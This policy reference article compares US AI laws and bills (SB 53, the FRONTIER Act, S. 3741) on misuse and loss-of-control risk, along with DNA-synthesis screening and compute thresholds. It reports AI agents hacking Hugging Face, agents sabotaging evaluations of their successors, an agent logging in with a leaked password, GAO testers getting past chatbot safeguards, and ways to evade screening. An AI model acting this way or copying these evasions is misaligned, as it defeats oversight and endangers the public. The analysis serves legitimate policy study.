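# AI laws that cover both misuse and loss of control

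## Two catastrophic risks and how a law can miss one of them

Legislators who write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually consider two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a person uses an AI system as a weapon, or as an adviser on weapons. In the other, the system does something dangerous that nobody told it to do. These risks need partly different remedies, and a law can address one thoroughly without addressing the other. The examples here come mainly from the United States, where by the end of 2026 a few states had passed laws on the most capable AI models and Congress was still debating a federal law.

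### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and then make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, calls this malicious use. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states already routinely use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. The evidence on weapons is weaker. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, but this does not show that the models would.

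An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a program that acts on its own to complete tasks) to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and training had not revealed the mistake.

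Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, whether or not harm follows. The best-known example is from July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Misalignment is one cause of loss of control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that there are many others. According to the paper, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

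Many specialists use the term more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same wording to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophic and existential cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a policy paper on the risks of putting AI agents in charge of AI research, also counts temporary losses of control and notes that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and private companies.

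Whether loss of control has happened yet depends partly on the definition. An agent that was out of control for a weekend before engineers shut it down counts under the wide definition but not the narrow one. The wide definition is better for comparing laws, because a duty to report or a power to intervene is most useful while someone can still regain control of the system.

Some events are hard to classify under any definition. Suppose a user tells an agent to collect last year's invoices from a supplier's website. The site demands a password, so the agent finds a leaked one elsewhere online and logs in. The user meant no harm, so this is not misuse. The agent was pursuing the user's own goal, so it is hard to call it misaligned unless the word also covers using means that break social norms, as it does in Bengio and colleagues' definition. The user could have stopped the agent at any moment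 if he had been watching. The case fits best under loss of control, since neither the user nor the developer authorised the break-in, but a prosecutor might still look for a person to hold responsible.

Misuse could also lead to loss of control if someone deliberately set a system loose. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a person might act out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment to the system that leads them to remove its restrictions on ethical grounds. They are very unsure how common such people are, or whether such people could direct future systems at all.

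If a legal power depends on whether a danger is labeled misuse or loss of control, officials may spend the first days of an emergency arguing about the label. A risk-agnostic mechanism, meaning a legal duty or power that works the same way in either case, avoids that argument.

### Laws that copy the last incident

A law written after an incident tends to focus on how that incident happened. The drafters know those details well, the public wants to hear that it cannot happen again, and preventing the same sequence of events is the easiest promise to keep.

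After a bioweapon scare in which a man with no training in biology used a chatbot to grow a pathogen, a legislature might require AI companies to block questions about growing pathogens and identify the customers who ask them. It might also require laboratory suppliers to check who is buying. These rules are all designed to stop people with bad intentions. They would do nothing about an AI agent that escapes from a test environment on its developer's own servers, because the agent has no customer behind it and may never place an order with a supplier.

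The opposite case is closer to real life. In September 2026 Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. WLRN's survey of pending bills, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, reports that they cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without humans noticing. Their bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how to discover and control AI agents. The resulting guidelines would cover how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

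Such guidelines may be good containment policy, but they do little to stop people from getting weapons advice from AI. An organisation that follows them should catch a stray agent sooner, and perhaps also an employee who uses an agent to commit a crime. However, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a toxin may not use an agent at all. The guidelines also wouldn't reach someone at home with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside a monitored environment.

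The split is avoidable because both risks depend on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Misuse also requires the capabilities and the opportunity, but a person's intention takes the place of the system's propensity. A rule based on what a model can do therefore has some chance of covering both risks. That chance mostly disappears if the rule depends on who the customer is, or on whether an agent acted unasked.

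### Four questions for comparing provisions

The following four questions are this reference's own way of comparing the cases. They do not come from any statute.

1. *Which models and firms does the provision cover?* American drafters often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, and then add a test of the firm's size. That suits loss of control fairly well, since the worry there centres on the most capable general-purpose systems. Misuse can also involve a small specialised model trained on biological data, which may sit far below the line.

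2. *At what stage does it apply: training, internal use or release?* Outsiders usually cannot misuse a model before its release unless they steal it. Loss of control can begin much earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a "misalignment cycle" in which misaligned agents help to build their own successors and sabotage the evaluations that would expose the problem, so that the developer puts each more capable successor to work with too few safeguards. All of this could happen before any customer touches the model, and a law that starts at release would start too late.

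3. *What event or finding triggers it?* If the trigger is a malicious user, a runaway agent never sets it off. If the trigger is autonomous conduct, a criminal who supervises every step stays clear of it. A trigger that requires an injury comes late for both.

4. *What power does it give?* Closing an account stops one misuser and has no effect on an agent running inside the company. An order to suspend the model could stop either, provided that someone still has the means to suspend it. With an open-weight model nobody does, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

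A provision can do well on three of these and fail on the fourth. For example, a power to suspend any model at any stage is little use against loss of control if the official must first identify a criminal.

### The statutory definition of catastrophic risk

One definition of these triggers has spread among American AI laws and bills. A version appears in SB 53, California's statute on frontier developers (text on Counsel Stack). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, repeats it with a few changes. Both cover frontier models, which they define as broadly trained general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later modifications by the developer.

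Both define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will materially contribute to very large harm. This wording covers a model even if the developer uses it only internally. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things.

| Conduct of the model | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Risk mainly covered |
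|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with a weapon | Expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help, not publicly available, to develop or release any of these or a cyber weapon | Misuse |
| Acting without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human | Essentially the same | Both |
| Evading control | Control of the developer or user | The same | Loss of control |

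The weapons provision is about misuse, because assistance implies someone who receives it. SB 53 does not list cyber weapons, so it can miss a criminal who directs a model through an attack on a power grid and approves each step himself. The attack is not one of the four listed weapon types, and his supervision keeps the conduct outside the oversight provision. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding cyber weapons, at least where the model gave help that was not publicly available.

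That last phrase creates another difference, because California's test is how good the help is and the federal test is how scarce it is. An AI model that patiently explains published papers to a novice might count as giving expert-level assistance under SB 53 but fall outside the federal bill. Neither text covers a risk from information that is publicly accessible in similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind.

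The oversight limb comes closest to risk-agnostic wording because it applies regardless of who wanted the crime. It covers a criminal who launches an agent and leaves it unsupervised, as well as an agent that starts an intrusion unprompted. It would arguably also cover the agent that fetched the invoices with a leaked password, if the damage were large enough. But its list of crimes is short and omits arson, for example.

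The control limb matches loss of control in the wide sense, since the drafters did not require that regaining control be difficult. Because the word "or" separates developer and user, the limb appears to cover a model that obeys its user while evading its developer's controls. That would include cases where someone frees a system deliberately. It does not cover the theft of a model's parameters, because the model itself has not evaded anyone's control. Both texts deal with that theft separately, among the incidents that developers must report.

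All of this conduct must also meet the same harm test, which requires death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The test covers potential harm, so nobody needs to have died yet. An attack that could kill 40 people would still fall below the threshold. Ten thousand thefts of $200,000 each come to $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether they form a single incident, and neither definition explains how to decide. Stolen state secrets or a manipulated election may cause enormous harm without meeting the test, because there may be no casualties and no obvious property value. Both texts count intangible property, but the federal bill excludes any fall in the value of equity, so a collapse in the victim's share price would not count toward the $1 billion.

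The harm test uses the same numbers for every kind of conduct, but it is probably harder to meet for loss of control. A weapon's victims can be roughly estimated. An agent that has copied itself to outside servers and so far done nothing else has evaded control, but to call this a catastrophic risk, somebody must show that mass death or a billion-dollar loss is foreseeable and material. That may be impossible with a system whose goals nobody understands. The FRONTIER Act partly compensates elsewhere by counting loss of control as a reportable incident even when nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury.

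There is still a fair case for a high threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with what their developers or users intended. Without a harm test, every agent that ignored an instruction might trigger duties meant for catastrophes, and the agency in charge would have more trivial cases than it could handle.

Both definitions also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion is easy to understand for deliberate military or intelligence use, but the definitions leave unclear whether it applies when a model escapes control during a lawful federal operation.

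### US law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that states were moving ahead without one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as three closely related state statutes on frontier safety. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 threshold, but it died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

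The FRONTIER Act, the most developed federal proposal, provides for published safety frameworks, outside audits and emergency orders against dangerous models. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would reverse much of this restriction and keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

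The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, while Donald Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan openings on frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Pending bills range from requiring a shutdown capability to banning superintelligence. The AI measure most likely to pass before the new Congress sits in January is a set of export controls on advanced chips in the annual defence bill. These controls concern sales to China and Chinese access to computing power, and would place no safety duties on American developers for either misuse or loss of control.

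## DNA-synthesis screening and customer checks: remedies designed for misuse

If someone used an AI system to build a biological weapon, Congress would probably turn first to the companies that sell synthetic DNA. A proposal is ready, and in June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a legal duty to screen DNA orders. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Three weeks later, US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House and quoted the letter's warning that AI may erode "the knowledge barriers which have historically prevented bad actors from obtaining biological weapons". The argument is that if the knowledge becomes easy to get, the government should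 control access to the materials.

### How screening works

Researchers can order DNA by entering a sequence on a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. Some companies charge as little as 7 to 9 cents per base pair (one "letter" of the sequence), according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), so a gene of 1,000 letters may cost less than $100. Screening adds several checks between order and delivery.

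The supplier's software compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 federal framework called for suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. A stretch counted as a "sequence of concern" if its best match was an organism or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had an identical stretch. Without this exception, suppliers would spend much of their time investigating routine research, because dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with harmless relatives. The anthrax bacterium, for example, has many genes in common with ordinary soil bacteria.

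A buyer can try to evade screening by ordering pieces too short to flag and joining them later. The latest federal policy, issued in November 2026, therefore lowers the minimum length for screening to 50 nucleotides. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks an attacker could still order many small fragments from different suppliers, none of whom would see the whole. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article.

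AI design software may produce a molecule that works like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence, which screening against known sequences could miss. From October 13, 2026, federal standards were due to require suppliers to also catch sequences whose function is dangerous. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

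The supplier also checks the customer. An order for a toxin gene that may be reasonable from a university vaccine laboratory calls for questions when it comes from a month-old company at a residential address. If the answers don't satisfy the supplier, it can refuse the order and report it. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes federal health guidance recommending that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern and that all parties record the transfer.

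Benchtop synthesisers print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. The November policy therefore requires the machine itself to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

### From a funding condition to pending bills

American screening began as a reaction to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private companies took the first steps to prevent misuse of the technology. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, call the decades since "a progression of reactive steps". Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary.

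On April 29, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework that made DNA-synthesis screening a condition of federal money for life sciences research. Grantees could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. On May 5, 2025, an executive order on the safety of biological research required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

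The new policy requires stronger proof that suppliers screen orders. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these requirements can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

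According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. The larger gap is that the policy covers only people and organisations with federal research funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker spending his own money could buy from that supplier. He might also use an older benchtop machine. The policy applies to new machines and encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

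Only Congress can close the first of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules requiring these companies to screen orders and verify "the identity and legitimacy of customers". It would also have to provide for a shared mechanism to detect orders split between suppliers. Auditors would test suppliers at random, and violations could cost a company up to $750,000. However, the bill does not itself require suppliers to keep records or to refuse or report flagged orders, so those duties would depend on the regulations.

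A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August 31. H.R. 3029, a milder bill that would support voluntary standards, has got further. The House passed it in July, and it would authorise $5 million a year for NIST, according to BillTrack50. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". All three bills will lapse when the new Congress sits in January. NTI wants sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the new session.

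Rules requiring DNA-synthesis screening and customer checks would start with unusually broad support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that both parties and much of the industry favour them, though she lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. She also suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to the US market.

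### Identity checks for cloud customers

The Senate bill's findings warn of new pathogens made by "bad actors", and Cotton's description uses the same phrase, as quoted in National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill's sponsors have in mind someone who wants to cause harm and may have advice from an AI model, but who still needs to buy the DNA from someone else.

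Similar reasoning supports identity checks on customers who rent computing power. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which most organisations rent from a cloud provider. The provider could verify customers' identities first, much as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to run such checks on foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

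These checks are designed for a dangerous customer who needs someone else's computers. They can help against a foreign hacking group that rents servers under a false name, but they do less against a group that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware. The 2024 proposal also would not have required providers to identify American customers.

### Refusal safeguards and vetted access

AI developers also check what users ask for. They train models to refuse certain requests, and many add separate filters that scan the user's messages and the model's answers. A filter might block detailed instructions for growing a pathogen even if the user has gotten the model to write them.

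A vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask an AI model the same question. A developer that blocks the question for everyone loses legitimate users, so it may offer a less restricted version of the model to people whose identity and work it has checked. This practice, called vetted access, resembles the customer check at a DNA supplier.

These safeguards are designed for cases where the danger comes from a user's request. How much harm a refusal prevents depends on how much the answer would have helped the user cause it, which uplift tests are meant to measure. The safeguards are weak for open-weight models, because a user can retrain the model to comply and run it without the developer's filters.

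### When the danger starts inside the company

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a misaligned agent could sabotage tests by altering some results to make its successor appear safer than it is.

DNA-synthesis screening doesn't catch the agent because it hasn't ordered any DNA. Identity checks don't help because the agent runs on the company's own servers, or on servers rented through an account the company opened years ago under its real name. Filters built to catch weapons requests would have only a few edits to a spreadsheet or a testing script to examine, and they may not be running at all if the company's researchers use an internal version without them. Vetted access doesn't help either, because the developer trusts its own staff most.

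Refusal training might carry over a little to loss of control, because it changes the model itself. A model that has learned not to design pathogens for users may be less inclined to design one unprompted. But like the agent in the coin experiment, it could have learned the wrong lesson, and turn down requests that look suspicious without any wider aversion to the harm. Refusing to help with weapons is also weak evidence about whether a model will tamper with its own tests.

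### How far bottleneck controls transfer

Supporters of screening can fairly reply that a dangerous sequence is dangerous whoever orders it, and that screening software gives the same result for a student, a terrorist or an AI agent. S. 3741 places the duty to screen on the supplier, who would not have to prove that anyone meant harm. To this extent, sequence screening is risk-agnostic, even though its sponsors were thinking of human attackers.

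DNA-synthesis screening also works regardless of which AI model was used, because a person or agent using a small biological design tool or an open-weight model may still need to buy DNA.

The customer check works less well against loss of control than the sequence check does. Suppose a biotechnology company lets an AI agent manage its purchasing, and the agent orders parts of a controlled virus because it has concluded that they would speed up a research project. The sequence check flags the order, but the supplier then finds that the customer is a real company with a good payment record and a plausible reason to work on viruses. If the supplier's staff phone the company, they may learn that nobody there knows about the order, and the call could stop it. S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to institutions with a record of legitimacy, which is sensible for a busy university but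 could remove the phone call. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a named person at the customer's end to confirm every flagged order.

The rule for benchtop synthesisers may be the best suited to preventing loss of control. An AI agent running an automated laboratory could try to print a sequence without contacting a supplier, and a machine that rejects unauthorised jobs would block the attempt. But the new policy ties this protection to federal funding, and older machines remain in use.

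A fine of $750,000 can frighten a company into screening orders properly, and the prospect of prison may deter a human buyer, but neither is likely to deter a misaligned AI agent. Stopping such an agent therefore depends on blocking its orders. The most capable systems may be the best at evading screening, for example by designing unfamiliar sequences or splitting an order among many suppliers. Screening is thus more likely to stop a clumsy or mistaken agent than the highly capable one that worries specialists most.

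Identity checks could also hinder an escaped AI agent trying to rent servers for a copy of itself, because it would need an account and a means of payment, as a human criminal would. But the agent could avoid the check by stealing someone's account or breaking into servers. Filters on AI models offer limited protection against escaped agents too, since an agent that asks another company's model for weapons advice should get the same refusal as a human user.

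An AI agent can cause many serious harms without buying anything. If it is connected to the internet, it can break into a hospital's network or move money out of a bank. Inside its developer's systems, it can corrupt the training of the next model. Two of the three kinds of conduct in the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, acting without meaningful human oversight and evading control, can happen entirely on computers that someone else has already paid for.

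Even biological attacks don't always involve a DNA supplier. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that DNA can be modified in many ways without being synthesised from scratch. She supports screening as one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. These measures would help in any pandemic, including one started by an unsupervised AI agent.

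## The 10^26 compute threshold and the small models it misses

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI apply their main duties only to developers that used at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. DNA-synthesis screening, by contrast, works the same way whichever AI model helped write the DNA order. The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in 2023 through an executive order that lasted about 15 months, and legislators have kept copying it.

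### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden used the law only to demand information, telling the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The company had to describe its training plans, the ownership and protection of the model's parameters, and the results of its safety tests.

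Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain subjects. These included help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are mostly misuse concerns, and the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread, which is a loss-of-control concern.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

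Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, so the order also set provisional compute thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent, so the government would have known about most machines that could take a month or less to cross the model threshold.

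The biological threshold fitted the definition badly, because the definition required tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and a model trained only on DNA may have a few billion parameters and a narrow purpose. The provisional rule applied to "any model" above either threshold, so officials would probably have read it as covering small biological models. Otherwise the lower threshold would have applied to very few models.

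The Commerce Department could tighten or loosen the technical conditions and had to keep them up to date. But President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### How to estimate training compute

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

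6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, then about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

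6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. To cross it with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

A model's advertised size can overstate its training compute, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would take about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on the same data. That is less than half the compute needed for the 70-billion-parameter model, even though the trillion-parameter model is more than ten times as large.

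The formula is also less useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempted answers and learns from their scores. The compute used depends on how many attempts the model makes. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count this compute toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting one large training effort into several smaller ones.

### From California's veto to the federal bills

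In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

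Newsom was right that the threshold misses small models, but that is a better reason to add them than to leave large ones alone. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same gap. The text on Counsel Stack keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost test. It covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model stays outside the law however much compute went into it. California copied the higher threshold from Biden's order but not the lower one.

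The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is wider in this respect. It would require government testing of any AI system above 10^26 operations, whether or not the system is general-purpose. A large enough biological model would count, but the threshold is a thousand times the one Biden set for such models. The bill also treats releasing an open-source system as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the testing duty by giving the model away.

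Under that bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as a way to keep the threshold in line with technical progress. The process would be slow, because a joint resolution, like an ordinary bill, must pass both houses and then go to the president.

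The FRONTIER Act would give officials more freedom. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

This seems inconsistent with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same ability from less computation. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The evidence would then support a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary would have to leave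 it unchanged.

Allowing increases is sensible because, as chips get cheaper, ordinary companies may start to train models above 10^26 operations that no longer pose unusual risks, and rules meant for a few laboratories would then apply to hundreds of firms. The ban on reductions reassures small developers that an official will not suddenly bring them under the law. But Congress would have to lower the threshold itself whenever dangerous models could be built with less compute, and it has not yet passed even the first version of the law.

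Rep. Lori Trahan's planned rewrite may add a trigger that does not depend on size. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say it would impose disclosure and audit requirements on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Recursive self-improvement is specifically a loss-of-control concern.

### The case for counting computation

Developers know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, because they have to pay for the chips, so a legal duty based on compute can begin early. SB 53 covers a developer who has started to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computation to cross the threshold, even if the model isn't finished. If the duty depended on a dangerous test result instead, it couldn't begin until there was a model to test, and by then the company might already be using it.

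Large training runs are also hard to hide. They take thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers all see part of the activity. A government inspector could compare the compute a company reports with its bills. Test results are harder to check, partly because a developer can choose easy tests, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly.

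When developers use similar methods, models trained with more computation also tend to be better at many tasks. The link is loose, but it lets a legislature cover abilities that nobody can measure yet.

A high threshold also exempts most AI developers. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, stressed that the bill concerns only a handful of companies and that not every AI developer needs the same rules, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). For example, a university laboratory that trains a small model to classify tumours would have no paperwork to file.

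These are good reasons to use computation as a first filter, but they do not show that models below the threshold are safe. Descriptions of the bills sometimes obscure this distinction. For example, Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would set obligations according to what a system can do. The bill does require large developers to assess their models' capabilities, but only if those models exceed the computation threshold.

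### How dangerous capability ends up below the line

Specialised biological models are the clearest example of small models that the threshold misses. A model that learns from proteins or DNA doesn't need to write essays or computer code, so it can be useful to a biologist with a fraction of the compute a chatbot needs. In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company showed the danger by changing the scoring in their own software to favour toxicity. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them, and making a weapon takes much more than a prediction, but no compute threshold in current American law would have covered the software.

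Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities with relatively little compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens of such answers takes about 4.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/240 of the threshold. SB 53 has no provision for adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. Legislators could add one, though it would be hard to enforce against a company that had copied the answers secretly.

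According to a report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026), much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Republican committee chairmen who released the report are arguing for a tougher policy towards China, and "much" is hard to verify. But if they are even partly right, an American law could regulate American models thoroughly and never reach the Chinese models built with their capabilities.

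A user can also get better results from a small model by using more computation to run it. The model can reason for longer, or make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so producing a billion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations. Training it took 45,000 times as many. American compute thresholds count only the computation used to build a model, so even very heavy use of this kind would not change its legal status.

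Open-weight models follow the frontier closely. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes their spread in American business partly to "near-frontier performance", and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor have used them. If open-weight models trail by nine months, an ability that a closed model shows in January will be available to download in October.

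Some open-weight models may take more than 10^26 operations to train, and the thresholds do not exempt them. However, the legal duties fall on whoever trained the model. Under SB 53, a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. Someone who downloads a frontier model and uses a small amount of compute to retrain it to stop refusing requests is therefore not a frontier developer.

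### Misuse of small and open-weight models

Criminals have used models far below the threshold for years. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that could write fraudulent emails. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or one seven-thousandth of the threshold. The case shows that criminals will pay for a weak model that doesn't refuse them, but it doesn't show that a weak model can cause a catastrophe, because fraudulent emails fall far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

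Recent evidence on more serious attacks comes from large commercial systems. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They used two to plan a mass-casualty attack with explosives and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

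The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. But its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and the agency agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance. It also didn't run the same scenarios on small models, so the tests can't show whether size made a difference. They do show that a law covering only the biggest developers would still cover some important routes to misuse.

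It is harder to find a documented mass-casualty attack in which a small model was decisive. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as a future event and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. Including distributors is important because a threshold on training does not cover a website that hosts thousands of downloadable models but trained none of them.

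### Does the threshold suit loss of control better?

On balance, a training compute threshold suits the risk of losing control of an AI system. For the kind of loss of control that specialists fear most, a system has to plan over long periods, break into computers, hide what it is doing and resist attempts to stop it. Together, those abilities are close to general competence, which is what training compute tracks best. The threshold can also apply before a model is released, when loss of control may already have begun.

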